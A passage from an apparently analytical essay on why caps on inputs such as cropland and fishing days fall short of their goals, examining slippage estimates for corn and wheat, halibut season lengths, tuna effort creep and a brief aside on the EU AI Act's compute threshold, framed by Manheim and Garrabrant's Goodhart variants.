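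Adverse selection also occurs between farms when a program is voluntary. Ericksen and Collins describe two wheat growers who both expect a price of $3.65 a bushel. One harvests 45 bushels an acre at a variable cost of $35 an acre, and would need $2.87 for each bushel not grown to be as well off idling the land. The other harvests 35 bushels an acre at a cost of $65 and would accept $1.80. If the government offers both $2.70, only the less productive grower joins. Each idled acre then cuts output by 35 bushels instead of 45, and the government pays that grower $31.50 an acre more than the grower would have accepted.

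### Estimates for corn and wheat

The most detailed estimates of slippage in the national figures come from Love and Foster, in *Commodity Program Slippage Rates for Corn and Wheat* (1990). They studied American corn and wheat from 1964 to 1986, when farmers had to idle part of their land to qualify for many program benefits. Their slippage rate is an elasticity:

s = −(ΔY / Y) ÷ (ΔΠ / Π)

Y is the yield per planted acre. Π is the share of a crop's land that farmers plant, where the crop's land includes the acres they idle under the program. A rate of 50 percent means that idling 10 percent of the land raises yields on the rest by about 5 percent, so output falls by only about 5 percent. The definition leaves out some other ways a program can lose its effect, such as extra planting by farmers who stay outside it and benefit from the higher prices.

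Yields rise and fall for many reasons, so Love and Foster estimated eight equations together:

- Three equations explain the yields of corn, wheat and soybeans by fertilizer per acre, a time trend for technology, rainfall, temperature and the share of land planted.
- Three equations explain fertilizer use on those crops by the price of fertilizer and the expected price of the crop.
- Two equations explain the share of corn and wheat land planted by the size of the required cut and by how the expected market price compared with the government's target price.

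Soybeans are in the model because they compete with corn for the same fields. Joint estimation matters because farmers decide how much to plant, how much to fertilize and whether to join a program as parts of one plan. A separate regression of yields on the amount of land idled could attribute the effect of one decision to another.

The estimated slippage rate was 48 to 58 percent for corn and 29 to 37 percent for wheat, varying with the share of land idled. Programs that idled corn land therefore cut output by about half the percentage by which they cut planted area. Most earlier estimates of slippage had been between 20 and 40 percent. The effect also ran in reverse in 1973, when the programs suddenly became unattractive and farmers brought idled land back into use. In the model, the larger planted area accounts for yield losses of up to 15 percent for corn and 10 percent for wheat. In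 a simple simulation with 5 percent of corn land idle, the price of corn would have been 8 percent higher without slippage.

However, Love and Foster could not tell how much of this came from land quality. A farmer with fewer acres can also give each one more time and attention, which raises yields whichever fields are idle. The model accounts for fertilizer separately but has no measure of family labor, management or land quality. The share of land planted stands in for all three, so the estimate combines their effects. Choosing the idle fields by lottery would separate land quality from the other two, because it would remove the effect of land quality and leave the effect of extra attention.

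### How poor was the idled land?

Another way to isolate land quality is to estimate what the idled acres would have produced. *Productivity of Diverted Cropland* (Weisgerber, 1969) did this for 1966, when government programs kept nearly 63 million acres out of production, about 19 percent of the land allocated to crops. It compared the productivity of idled and planted land, both within farms and between areas. Later economists report that it found idled acres would have yielded 80 to 90 percent as much as planted acres. Ericksen and Collins list the figures by crop: 90 percent for wheat, 85 for grain sorghum, 83 for barley, 82 for corn and 80 for cotton.

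These differences are too small to explain Love and Foster's rates. If farmers idle a share d of the land, and it yields a fraction q of what the planted land yields, the part of the intended cut that land quality cancels is

(1 − d)(1 − q) / (1 − d(1 − q))

With 19 percent of the land idle, this comes to slippage of about 15 percent for corn and 8 percent for wheat, roughly a quarter of Love and Foster's rate for each crop. For the yield gap alone to produce slippage of 45 percent, the idled land would have to yield only half as much as the rest. Weisgerber may have understated the gap, because the data limited how well the study could capture differences between fields on the same farm, which are the differences a farmer knows best.

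Hoag, Babcock and Foster (1991), in *Field-Level Measurement of Land Productivity and Program Slippage*, sampled farms in six North Carolina counties and laid soil maps over aerial photographs to estimate how much corn each of 4,155 fields would yield under average management. Because the calculation assumes the same management for every field, the estimates differ only because of the land. They then checked which fields the farmers had planted with corn and which they had idled between 1985 and 1988.

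The idled fields were on average 98 percent as productive as the planted ones, a statistically significant but tiny difference, even though farmers had poorer fields they could have idled. In Edgecombe County in 1987, idling the worst fields first would have raised the average corn yield by 9.6 percent, but the farmers' actual choices raised it by 1.2 percent. In Yadkin County, farmers idled better land than they planted in two of the years. Local advisers explained that people there often grew corn as a rotation crop or wildlife cover and focused on other business.

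A farmer loses least by idling the least profitable field, which need not be the one with the lowest yield. Fields that are small, steep, oddly shaped or far from the farmstead are expensive to work. Weisgerber mentions such reasons, as do Hoag and colleagues, and crop rotation also matters. Of the five fields, a farmer might give up the one that yields 40 bushels because it is across a river. The choice is still deliberate, but its effect on output can be close to that of choosing a field at random.

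In the North Carolina study, about 59 percent of the idled land was in fields that farmers had split between uses, and Hoag and colleagues could not tell which part of a split field lay idle. If farmers idled the wet corners and thin patches, the true difference was larger than the study found. The study also covers years when corn was a declining crop in the state. Still, the study and Weisgerber's figures together make it hard to attribute most of the slippage in corn to land quality. Extra labor and management on the planted acres more likely explain much of the rest, although neither study measured them.

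### Cotton from 1953 to 1955

Cotton seems at first to be the clearest case of farmers keeping their best land. Allotments returned in 1954, and the harvested area fell about 30 percent, from 24 million acres in 1953 to 17 million in 1955. Yields per acre rose by nearly 30 percent, so output fell by only about a tenth, from over 16 million bales to nearly 15 million. The USDA Economic Research Service had no doubt that removing the least productive land was a major reason for the higher yields.

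If the 17 million acres that stayed in cotton were no more productive in 1955 than in 1953, the land growers gave up must have yielded only about a quarter as much per acre as the land they kept. That is a much wider gap than anyone has measured. If the abandoned land had yielded 80 percent as much, as Weisgerber estimated for idled cotton land in 1966, giving it up would have raised the average yield by about 6 percent. Even if it had yielded half as much, the rise would have been 18 percent.

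Weisgerber's figure may be too high for 1953, since the poorest cotton land could have gone out of use before 1966. But the regional pattern also counts against the simple story that the worst land went first. The West, where irrigated cotton had relatively high yields, lost 45 percent of its cotton acreage between 1953 and 1955. The Southeast lost 36 percent, the Delta states 33 percent and the Southwest 22 percent. Growers could keep their own best fields, but the division of the national cut among farms took a disproportionate share from high-yielding irrigated land.

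Two harvests are also weak evidence, because a good or bad season can hide the effect of a program. Between 1955 and 1957 the harvested area fell by another 20 percent, and this time output fell by 25 percent, from 14.7 million bales to 11 million. That fall in yield is no reason to think growers had started to give up their best land. Keeping the better fields probably explains part of the rise in yields up to 1955, but the national totals are not enough to tell how much.

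The second round of cuts does show selection between farms. In 1958 growers in the Southeast put 47 percent of their cotton allotment into the Soil Bank's voluntary one-year reserve, while those in the West put in 6 percent. Ericksen and Collins report a similar split in 1984, when California's cotton yields were double the national average. Farmers there enrolled only 28 percent of their eligible acreage in that year's program, compared with 74 percent elsewhere, although a limit on payments per person also discouraged large farms.

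### Remedies

The simplest response is to idle more land. If the farmer gives up the worst land first, the program has to idle a third of the land instead of a fifth to reduce the output of the five fields by 20 percent. That means all of the 20-bushel field and two thirds of the 30-bushel one. This is also the cheapest way to grow less wheat, if the fields cost the same to work, because the good land stays in use. Ericksen and Collins cite an estimate that a program aimed at the most marginal land could have matched the 1978 production cut for 25 percent less money than one paying a uniform rate. But the government has to know which land farmers will choose to idle, and the evidence from North Carolina suggests that it may guess badly.

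Retiring whole farms prevents a farmer from idling the poor fields and planting the good ones. The Soil Bank's long-term program, the Conservation Reserve, moved toward whole-farm retirement, which accounted for 71 percent of its land by 1960. Yet the USDA Economic Research Service reports that estimated yields on land in the reserve were about 30 percent below those on all cropland. The program had stopped much of the selection between fields but not between farms, because it appealed most to farmers who were struggling or ready to retire.

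A related rule, called offsetting compliance, requires people who operate several farms to stay within the limits on all of them to receive benefits on any, so that they cannot enroll their worst farm and expand planting on their best. Ericksen and Collins warn that this creates conflict between operators and their landlords when the farms have different owners, because all the owners must agree to take part.

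Governments can also ask farmers to bid for the payment they would accept. In 1983 the US government used surplus crops to pay some farmers for leaving land idle, and invited bids from those willing to idle all the land they had registered for a crop. The standard payment for a smaller cut was 95 percent of the farm's normal yield for wheat and 80 percent for corn. The accepted bids averaged 86 and 73 percent. Bidding reduces overpayment to farmers who would have accepted less. Farmers can still offer poor land, but officials can compare each bid with the output it would remove.

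Weighting acres by yield corrects the error. If the program requires the farmer to give up 40 bushels' worth of land, the 20-bushel field covers only half of the requirement, and every permitted choice reduces output by the same amount. Soil maps like those in the North Carolina study could supply the weights. Harvest records could too, but they partly reflect luck. Suppose two fields both yield 40 bushels in a normal year, but last year one gave 45 and the other 35. A farmer who gets credit for last year's yields will idle the field that gave 45, and the program will overstate the cut in output by 5 bushels. Averaging the records over several years would shrink that error, as it did for the ranking of fishing vessels.

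## Cuts deeper than past experience: the extremal variant

Better records can help correct for luck in last year's yields, but they don't show what happens at levels of planting or fishing that nobody has tried. If a fleet has always fished between 900 and 1,100 days a year, the authority managing it has to guess how much the fleet would catch in 500. In the extremal variant, such guesses go wrong because the proxy relates to the goal differently outside the observed range.

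Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two forms of the extremal variant. In model insufficiency, a single relation holds everywhere, but the regulator knows only a simplified version that fits the available data. In a change of regime, as in the earlier model with a threshold, a different process takes over beyond some point. For example, wind speed depends on height one way near the ground and another way above the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere. A faulty instrument can have the same effect. If a gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for, the relation between recorded wind speed and damage changes at the gauge's limit.

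### A test by depth

A regulator who sets an input cap also decides how far outside the observed range to go. (AI developers make a similar choice when they set a KL budget, a limit on how far training may move a model's output probabilities from their starting point.) If a failure is extremal, the forecast should be accurate for caps inside the range and get worse the further the cap is outside it.

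Suppose fish become harder to find as the fleet keeps fishing, so that the catch in tonnes from E days is

Q = 30E − 0.01E²

The authority does not know this formula. It draws a straight line through the catches at 900 and 1,100 days:

forecast = 9,900 + 10E

The forecast exceeds the true catch by 0.01(E − 900)(E − 1,100). At 1,000 days it is 100 tonnes too low, out of 20,000. It is 300 tonnes too high at 800 days, 2,400 too high at 500 and 6,300 too high at 200. This error is an example of model insufficiency, and it grows faster than the distance from the range.

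The error favors the authority, because the cap reduces the catch by more than expected. A fleet with no fishing days catches nothing, whatever the line predicts. When output is impossible without the capped input, a deep enough cut must reduce output. For a cap to fall further short of expectations as it tightens, something else usually has to change too.

The earlier example of an owner with two interchangeable inputs, where output was 20√(E + X), includes such a change. Caps of 90, 80 and 70 on E reduce output from 200 to 190, 179 and 167, as a regulator who knew only the formula for E would predict. When the cap is below 64, the owner makes up the difference with X and output stays at 160, even under a cap of 25, where the regulator would predict 100. The failure is causal because it comes from the owner's response to the rule, and extremal because that response begins only when the cap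 falls below 64.

A shortfall that appears even under mild caps, well within past experience, therefore needs another explanation. The test also works only if the regulator chose the depth of the cut for reasons unrelated to productivity and little else changed in the meantime.

### Halibut seasons of a few days

The Pacific halibut is a large flatfish that crews catch on long lines of baited hooks. Kotlarov (2018) describes in *Development and Evolution of the Alaska Halibut and Sablefish Fisheries* how the fishing season shrank from about 125 days in 1975 to about 25 in 1980 and two or three by the late 1980s, while harvests stayed high. This looks like a large-scale extremal failure.

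Kotlarov gives the 1980 harvest as nearly 80 million pounds, but the regulator's own records show 21.9 million, down from 27.6 million in 1975. The 1975 figures come from the International Pacific Halibut Commission's *Annual Report 1975* (1976). Hoag, Peltonen and Sadorus (1993), in *Regulations of the Pacific Halibut Fishery, 1977–1992*, give the later ones. For the Gulf of Alaska north and west of Cape Spencer, whose regulatory boundaries moved a little over the period, they show:

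| Year | Days open | Catch limit (million lb) | Catch (million lb) | Catch per day (million lb) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 128 | 12 | 13.3 | 0.10 |
| 1978 | 43 | 11 | 11.6 | 0.27 |
| 1980 | 20 | 10 | 12.2 | 0.61 |
| 1988 | 4 | 44 | 44.9 | 11.2 |

Catch per day rose almost sixfold between 1975 and 1980, and another eighteenfold by 1988. At the 1975 rate, the 20 days of fishing in 1980 would have produced 2.1 million pounds. Starting from 1975 exaggerates the change somewhat, because fishing was poor that year. In 1972 boats took 25.9 million pounds from these waters in 136 days, and the daily catch in 1980 was only about three times as high. But the seasons had certainly become shorter than any in past experience. Skud, a former director of the Commission, lists season lengths back to 1932, and none in the Gulf was shorter than 52 days until 1977.

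The column of catch limits undermines the comparison. The Commission's main control was a limit on pounds, and it closed the season when boats reached that limit. The length of the season was therefore roughly

days = catch limit ÷ catch per day

If boats catch six times as much per day and the limit stays the same, the season lasts a sixth as long and the total catch hardly changes. The table would show much the same pattern even if short seasons didn't change how anyone fished. Managers shortened the season because fishing power had grown, so the short season was at least partly an effect of higher daily catches.

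Fishing power had grown for several reasons. Skud reports that the number of licensed vessels rose from 497 in 1975 to 1,462 in 1981, not counting thousands of smaller boats that needed no license. Some fishermen joined because they expected the authorities to restrict entry and wanted a record of halibut fishing that would qualify them for a license. Until 1976, many crews had also followed a voluntary program under which a typical halibut vessel stayed in port for eight days between trips. When the program ended, each boat could fish more days of the open season. Hoag, Peltonen and Sadorus also cite better hooks and navigation. The halibut stock grew sharply in the early 1980s as well.

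As the season shrank, crews looked for ways to work faster, and more of them installed automated hook strippers, which tear the hook out of the fish as the line comes in. Undersized halibut that crews threw back were three times as likely to die if a stripper had removed the hook than if someone had removed it by hand. The Commission banned the devices in 1987.

Openings within a single year are better to compare, because the fleet changed less between them than from year to year. In 1977, 1978, 1980 and 1982 the Commission opened the Gulf, or its central part, for two or three periods of different lengths. In three of those years boats caught less per day in the last and shortest opening than in the first. In 1980 they caught 21 percent more per day in a four-day opening in July than in a sixteen-day opening that began in May. The comparison is imperfect because the earlier openings had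 already removed fish and some crews may have left for the salmon season. But if shorter openings alone had multiplied the daily catch, the increase should be clearer in these figures.

The extreme shortness of the season did cause one problem. In 1987 boats in the central Gulf took 27.2 million pounds in two 24-hour openings, which left 3.8 million pounds under the limit. Another unrestricted day could have brought in more than three times that amount. The Commission responded by limiting how much each vessel could land, and in the western Gulf it also held an opening of only 12 hours. Counting the season in whole days had controlled the catch precisely enough when a day accounted for 1 percent of the year's total, but it was too coarse once a day accounted for nearly half.

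### Tobacco, rice, peanuts and cotton

American acreage allotments are a test case where officials did choose the size of the cut. If the allotments had failed in the extremal way, mild cuts would have worked as planned and deep ones would have fallen short. The USDA Economic Research Service concluded nearly the opposite about the 1950s, that an allotment could reduce a crop's output if it cut the acreage far enough.

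The area of corn harvested for grain fell by less than 4 percent when allotments returned in 1954 and 1955, and corn output rose to record levels by the end of the decade. The cuts were much deeper for tobacco, peanuts and rice. The harvested area of tobacco fell by about a third between 1951 and 1960. Peanuts fell from 2.2 million acres in 1950 to 1.4 million in 1960, and rice from 2.5 million in 1954 to 1.6 million in 1960. Farmers produced less of all three crops in 1959 and 1960 than in the early 1950s, but output fell by a smaller proportion than acreage because yields rose.

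Comparing crops is a weak test of how the depth of a cut matters, however, because their yields grew at different rates for reasons that had little to do with the allotments. Cotton's harvested area, for example, fell by 41 percent between 1952 and 1960, more than tobacco's, yet growers produced about as much cotton in 1960 as before the allotments. This was partly because cotton growing was moving to irrigated land in the West.

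Cotton is a more useful case because the same crop was cut twice. The first cut reduced the harvested area by 30 percent between 1953 and 1955, to 16.9 million acres, but output fell by only about a tenth. By 1958 the area had fallen by another 30 percent, to 11.8 million acres, and output fell by 22 percent. Growers had harvested 17.8 million acres as recently as 1950, so the first cut ended near the edge of recent experience and the second went far beyond it. The second cut reduced output by more than twice as much, the reverse of what an extremal failure would produce. However, the second cut also relied largely on Soil Bank payments, and weather affects any comparison of single harvests, so depth cannot explain the whole difference.

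There is a simple reason why deeper cuts in land might work better. On the earlier farm with five fields, a farmer who always gives up the worst one first gets these results:

| Fields idled | Expected cut (bushels) | Actual cut (bushels) | Share of expected cut lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| 2 | 80 | 50 | 38% |
| 3 | 120 | 90 | 25% |
| 4 | 160 | 140 | 13% |
| 5 | 200 | 200 | 0% |

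The farmer soon runs out of poor land to give up. At each step the program loses a smaller share of the expected cut, although the loss in bushels first rises from 20 to 30. A test that compares cuts of different depths therefore has to specify whether it measures the loss as a share or in bushels.

Love and Foster built a similar pattern into their estimates for corn and wheat. In their equation the slippage rate is

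s = −aΠ

where Π is again the planted share of the crop's land and a is a negative constant. As farmers idle more land, Π falls and slippage falls with it. Love and Foster expected this because the fields that remain in use should become more alike. But they chose the equation with that belief in mind, and when they tried several other forms, including quadratic and logarithmic ones, none was clearly better. The range of rates they report for each crop is therefore no evidence that deeper cuts work better. It comes from multiplying a single estimated constant by a changing share of land.

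The record also doesn't cover very deep cuts, because the law set minimum allotments for cotton, rice and peanuts. The USDA Economic Research Service thought lower allotments for rice and peanuts would have reduced supplies further. It argued that the government would have to retire much more land if it relied mainly on land retirement to balance production with demand.

### Tightening in steps

A cap is most likely to fail extremally when people can do without the capped input but the alternative is too expensive under a mild limit. Farmers in the 1950s could grow more tobacco on each acre, but they still needed land. A fishing fleet also needs days at sea, but enough boats with good enough gear can fit a year's fishing into very few of them. An owner who would never pay for that extra capacity in a four-month season may do so when the season lasts a week.

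Gradual tightening can reveal the point at which the alternative becomes worthwhile. In the example with two interchangeable inputs, a regulator who lowers the cap by 10 units at a time sees output fall as predicted at 90, 80 and 70. At 60, output is 160 instead of the predicted 155. This small discrepancy shows that the owner has started to use the alternative. A regulator who goes straight from 100 to 50 gets 160 instead of 141 and cannot tell whether the owner would have responded the same way to a milder cap.

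However, the regulator cannot tell from the successful steps to 90, 80 and 70 that the relation will break down at 64, so it has to check after every step and be willing to stop. Model insufficiency is easier to detect early, because the error grows smoothly and the regulator can see the curve after several small steps.

Tightening a cap slowly also gives other things time to change. If a regulator tightens a cap over ten years while boats or seeds improve every year, the shortfall will grow as the cap gets deeper, even if depth isn't the cause. Keeping the cap unchanged for a similar fleet or group of farms would help to separate the effect of depth from that of better boats or seeds. Loosening the cap again for a season would also help, because a failure that depends only on depth should disappear when the cap returns to its old range, while the better gear and seed will remain.

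## Rising productivity that the rule did not cause

Boats and seeds improve even where no input is capped. If a fleet would have bought satellite navigation with or without a limit on fishing days, the extra fish it catches per day as a result come from background productivity growth, a rise in output per unit of the capped input that would have happened anyway. This growth means that a fixed number of days restrains the catch less each year, which can look just like circumvention even though nobody has tried to get around the rule.

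None of the four variants describes this rise in productivity. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as one that optimization produces, but here the relation between days and catch would change in the same way if the authority counted days without limiting them. The regressional variant requires selection on an imperfect measure, the causal variant requires an intervention that alters the relation, and the adversarial variant requires an agent who exploits the rule. In the extremal variant, the proxy itself moves to a new level. The fleet does end up in conditions that nobody has observed before, but it can fish the same 800 days every year and still catch more. The closest match is the out-of-date model in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, which an authority can have without a cap.

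### How fast catching power grows

Fisheries scientists describe the pressure of a fleet on a stock as

F = qE

F is fishing mortality, the rate at which fishing removes fish from the stock. E is effort, such as days at sea, and q is catchability, the share of the stock that one unit of effort catches. Suppose a day of fishing takes 0.02 percent of the stock. A fleet that fishes 1,000 days then has a fishing mortality of 0.2, and a limit of 800 days lowers it to 0.16. If q grows by a fraction g each year while the limit stays the same, fishing mortality returns to 0.2 after n years, where

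n = ln(1.25) / ln(1 + g)

Two averages for g are widely used. *Effort creep in longline and purse seine CPUE* (Hoyle, 2024), a paper for the Indian Ocean's tuna commission, cites a 2014 review by Ole Eigaard and colleagues that found a mean of 3.2 percent a year across a range of studies. According to the University of British Columbia, Deng Palomares and Daniel Pauly analyzed more than 50 studies in 2019 and found an average of about 2 percent a year, enough to double a fleet's fishing power in 35 years. Rising catchability undoes a 20 percent cut in fishing days in about 7 years at the higher rate and about 11 years at the lower.

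The underlying studies use several methods, and each has limits. Some researchers compare boats that have a device with boats that don't. In Australia's northern prawn fishery, where owners also lengthened their headropes, trawlers with satellite positioning had 4 percent more fishing power than trawlers without it. Those that also had a plotter had 7 percent more in the first year and 12 percent more by the third, as crews learned to use it. This method works only while some boats still lack the device, and it leaves out unrecorded improvements, such as better advice from shore.

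Other researchers measure how catch rates rise as newer boats replace older ones. For Japanese longliners in the western Pacific between 1980 and 1998, this method gave increases of 0.5 percent a year for bigeye tuna and 1.4 percent for yellowfin, but it leaves out improvements to boats already in the fleet. Comparing catch rates with an independent survey of the stock can in principle capture every source of productivity growth, but both series vary so much from year to year that the trend is hard to see.

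Estimates of how fast technology raises productivity can differ more between methods than between fisheries. *Management challenges from technological development in commercial fisheries* (Eigaard, 2010) tabulates earlier estimates. For five prawn fisheries in Queensland, researchers who matched interviews about equipment with logbook catches found that technology raised productivity by 0.3 to 1.7 percent a year from 1988 to 2004. An engineering assessment of shrimp trawlers worldwide estimated 8 percent a year for 1980 to 1995. Growth of 8 percent a year would offset a 20 percent cut in inputs in about three years, while growth of 0.3 percent would take more than 70.

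Short studies also tend to report faster growth than long ones. Palomares and Pauly fitted the relation

annual growth in percent = 13.8 × (years studied)^−0.511

which gives 4.3 percent for a ten-year study and 1.3 percent for a hundred-year one. They suggest that researchers often publish an estimate because an effective new device has just arrived, so the short studies overrepresent periods of fast change. Hoyle replies that the long studies probably err in the other direction, since they tend to omit equipment added to existing boats and the knowledge that crews accumulate. An average of 2 or 3 percent is therefore a reasonable starting assumption for a fleet that nobody has studied, but it is not a constant of nature.

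These averages don't isolate background growth either, because they include fleets that fished under restrictions. Eigaard argues that technology spreads almost regardless of the rules in force. Danish trawler and gillnet skippers most often said they had bought new equipment to catch more fish, although Europe relied mainly on catch quotas. But the thesis also cites a clear exception from the Faroe Islands. When the islands replaced catch quotas with limits on effort, pair trawlers, which tow one net between two boats, raised their daily catch of saithe by 50 percent. Owners replaced old vessels with modern ones of the same nominal capacity that could tow faster and for longer. Rules can also slow growth. Hoyle mentions the Dutch herring fisheries, where the law prevented almost all technical change for more than 300 years.

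### What the cap itself changed

Separating the response to a cap from background growth requires estimating what would have happened without the cap. The fleet in the earlier example caught 20 tonnes a day before its limit of 800 days and 23 tonnes a day some years later. Suppose a similar fleet with no limit went from 20 to 22 tonnes a day over the same years, and the fish stock did not change. Then two of the three extra tonnes are background growth, and one is a response to the cap.

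The comparison also makes the rule look more effective. Measured against the old catch of 20,000 tonnes, the limit achieved 40 percent of the intended reduction. But without the limit, the fleet would now be catching 22,000 tonnes. A cut of one fifth from that level would be 4,400 tonnes, and the actual catch of 18,400 tonnes is 3,600 below 22,000. The limit therefore achieved 82 percent of the reduction it could have, and the owners did not undo most of its effect. Whatever the reason, the catch is still above 16,000 tonnes, which is a problem for an authority that wants to protect the stock.

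The USDA Economic Research Service found that between 1952 and 1960, American yields rose about as much on crops without marketing quotas as on the five crops with them. Output of the crops without quotas grew by 36 percent on 4 percent more land, which implies about 30 percent more per acre.

Yields of the quota crops and the other crops rose at very different times. Output per acre of the quota crops rose by roughly 30 percent between 1952 and 1955, as farmers cut back the area. In the next five years it rose by less than 10 percent, while yields of the other crops rose by about 30 percent. Prices do not explain the other crops' gains after 1955, since their prices fell by 38 percent from 1951 to 1960, compared with 12 percent for quota crops.

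Yields of quota crops fell behind those of uncapped crops while the caps applied. They should have kept growing faster if the caps had pushed farmers into ever more intensive methods. The caps therefore probably did not cause the long rise in American yields, which came mostly from fertilizer, better varieties and weed control that farmers also used on uncapped crops. The jump just after the acreage cuts is more likely to have been a response to the caps, since farmers were choosing which land to keep in those years. Giving up their poorest fields would have raised average yields, but only once.

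The comparison has weaknesses. The caps affected the comparison group too, because farmers switched wheat and cotton land to those crops. If that land was poorer than average for its new crops, it held down their yields just as yields of the quota crops were jumping. The comparison group also includes corn, which had allotments until 1958, though without penalties. Breeders made especially large gains with corn and sorghum.

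Wheat allotments reduced the harvest in 1954 and 1955, but by 1958 to 1960 farmers were producing nearly 15 percent more wheat than in 1951 to 1953, on about 20 percent less land. The USDA Economic Research Service attributes part of the increase to good weather. It also suggests that the record yield of 1958 owed much to fields that had lain fallow in the Soil Bank the year before. That part of the increase would be a delayed effect of the program itself, so a cap may cause some of the gains that come years later.

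### Tuna catches before and after the day limit

The Vessel Day Scheme seems to give owners a strong incentive to catch more fish per day, either by making more sets (a set is one lowering and hauling of the net) or by catching more in each. Hamer and Teears (2026), in *Examining Indicators of Effort Creep in the WCPO Purse Seine Fishery*, looked for both in data up to 2024. They work for the Pacific Community, the regional body that advises the island states on fisheries science.

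Hamer and Teears found no upward trend in sets per fishing day or catch per set in the states' waters. Vessels have made just under one set per fishing day since 2008, and the average catch per set has varied from year to year since 2007. Hamer and Teears counted days from satellite tracking because crews had increasingly misreported searching as transit in their logbooks. A slight sign of change appeared in 2024, when observers recorded the highest share yet of days with more than one set. Crews also made about 11,800 more sets on free-swimming schools that year than in 2023, many of which may have caught nothing.

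The clear rise in catching power came before the scheme, so it can't have been a response to the day limit. Between 1990 and about 2007, the catch per set on floating objects grew both inside and outside the states' waters, while the catch per set on free-swimming schools did not. In those years crews stopped relying on drifting logs and began to release their own fish aggregating devices, which they could find again by satellite buoy. Hamer and Teears think this was probably the most important period of effort creep in the fishery's history.

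Nobody knows why the growth stopped. Most buoys now carry echo sounders that estimate how many fish are underneath. People in the industry rated the sounders in a survey as the most important technology for improving catches around the devices, but the sounders may mainly save fuel and travel time. The scheme may also have held back catching power, because a device can drift into the waters of a state where the vessel has no days, and because longer vessels pay more per day. In the Atlantic and Indian Oceans, fleets have come to take about 80 percent of their catch around such devices, but in the western and central Pacific the share has stayed near half. If policy explains the difference, the rule slowed the growth in catching power rather than causing it. However, several policies changed at about the same time, and the comparison is of the share of the catch, not the catch per set.

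A flat catch per set can also hide trouble. If crews get better at catching fish while the stock shrinks, the two changes can cancel out. Purse seiners also aim for dense schools, so their catches can stay high even when fewer schools remain. To allow for the stock, Hamer and Teears calculate a rough measure of catchability:

q = (skipjack catch ÷ fishing days) ÷ estimated skipjack stock

Skipjack is the main species in the catch. *Examining Indicators of Effort Creep in the WCPO Purse Seine Fishery* (Hamer and Teears, 2025), the previous edition of the review, used a 2022 stock assessment that showed a decline since about 2010, and found that q was rising by about 2 percent a year. A new assessment in 2025 showed a stable stock. With that assessment, q is flat in the states' waters and rises by about 1 percent a year elsewhere.

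The new assessment weakens the worry about a hidden decline but does not remove it. The earlier stock estimate implied that a day of fishing had become about a quarter more effective between 2008 and 2021, but most of that increase disappeared when scientists revised the estimate. Hoyle warns that assessments based on catch rates usually overestimate fish stocks if they ignore effort creep, and that zero growth in catchability is rarely plausible over long periods. If the skipjack assessment has this bias, dividing by its stock estimate would hide the growth that the measure should detect. The best reading of the current data is still that the day limit has not caused the rise in catching power that its designers feared.

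### Compute thresholds in AI law

Some AI laws face the same kind of drift. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. This threshold triggers extra duties rather than capping computation, but it also uses a measurable input as a proxy for something harder to measure, the model's capabilities. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, developers could match a model that took 10^25 operations to train with an eighth as many two years later, well below the threshold. The current rate may differ, since the estimate ends in 2023. But the trend is older than the Act, and developers have reason to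 save on computation under any law, so the Act did not cause most of the drift. The Act lets the European Commission adjust the threshold as methods improve.

### Scheduled reductions

If catchability grows steadily, an authority can offset it by lowering the cap on a schedule. Scherrer and Galbraith (2020), in *Regulation strength and technology creep play key roles in global long-term projections*, use this rule in a computer model of the world's fisheries:

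E(t) = F* / q(t)

F* is the fishing mortality that the authority wants, and E(t) is the effort it allows in year t. When q rises by 3.2 percent, the authority cuts the allowed days by 3.1 percent. If q rises that much every year, a limit of 800 days falls to 584 after ten years. If q grows by 2 percent a year, the limit falls to 656.

The model recalculates the limit every year from a known value of q, which no real authority has. But a schedule of yearly cuts can help even if it relies on an inexact estimate. Suppose the authority plans for q to grow by 2 percent a year and the true rate is 3.2 percent. After ten years fishing mortality is 12 percent above the target, compared with 37 percent if the limit had stayed at 800 days. If the authority plans for 3.2 percent and the true rate is 2 percent, fishing mortality ends up 11 percent below the target. An authority that only wants to control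 the catch doesn't need to know whether crews improved their boats because of the cap, since the schedule works either way. The cause matters more when the authority wants to predict the effect of a tighter cap, because crews may respond to further cuts by raising productivity beyond its background growth.

Eigaard thinks effort limits will inevitably need regular reductions, and reports that the European Commission has considered projecting productivity growth of 2 to 4 percent a year for its fleets. A single rate would suit some fleets badly. In the thesis's table, technology adds an average of 2 percent a year for beam trawlers, which drag a net held open by a heavy beam, and 10 percent for longliners, though the estimates are rough. Growth is also uneven over time. Satellite positioning spread to 80 percent of southern Brittany's trawlers in three years. A study of 39 North Sea fleets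 found that many had periods of little growth interrupted by one or two large jumps.

Acreage programs would need a schedule of cuts too, although growing demand for food absorbs part of the extra output. The USDA Economic Research Service cited an estimate that if farmers kept harvesting the same area as in 1960, by 1965 they would produce a surplus equal to the output of 15 to 25 million acres. The legal minimum allotments for cotton, rice and peanuts hindered any such schedule.

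The tuna fishery shows the risk of cutting inputs on a fixed schedule. If the island states had cut their fishing days by 2 percent a year from 2008 to 2024, they would have given up more than a quarter of them, and much of the income from selling them, to offset growth in catching power that the latest figures do not show. Instead, they review the evidence every year and can lower the limit if catching power rises. This avoids needless cuts, but it relies on a stock estimate that a single new assessment can overturn.

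## The adversarial variant, and which description fits best

Background growth would happen without any rule, but owners chose to lengthen headropes and farmers chose to idle poor fields because doing so was profitable. The adversarial variant covers failures that a second party causes while pursuing its own goal. Manheim and Garrabrant split it into adversarial misalignment, where the regulator leaves that party's goal unchanged, and the cobra effect, where the regulator changes that goal by adding a reward, which the party then earns in a way that defeats the purpose.

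### Misalignment, Campbell's law and cobra effects

The 2018 paper describes misalignment in two slightly different ways. In the looser description, the agent has a goal that the regulator does not know about, or is not wary enough of, and acts on it independently. In the formal definition, the agent selects among possible states knowing that the regulator will later select on the metric. The Pacific halibut fishermen who fished to build a record for a future license fit the formal definition. An authority that grants licenses based on past fishing, hoping to protect people who depend on the fishery, will also license newcomers who fished mainly for the record.

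Campbell's law is the paper's main case of misalignment. It takes its name from the social scientist Donald Campbell, who warned that the more people rely on an indicator for decisions, the more others will corrupt it. In Manheim and Garrabrant's version, the agent sees which metric the regulator has chosen and then chooses one of its own:

M_R = G_R + X
M_A = G_A × X

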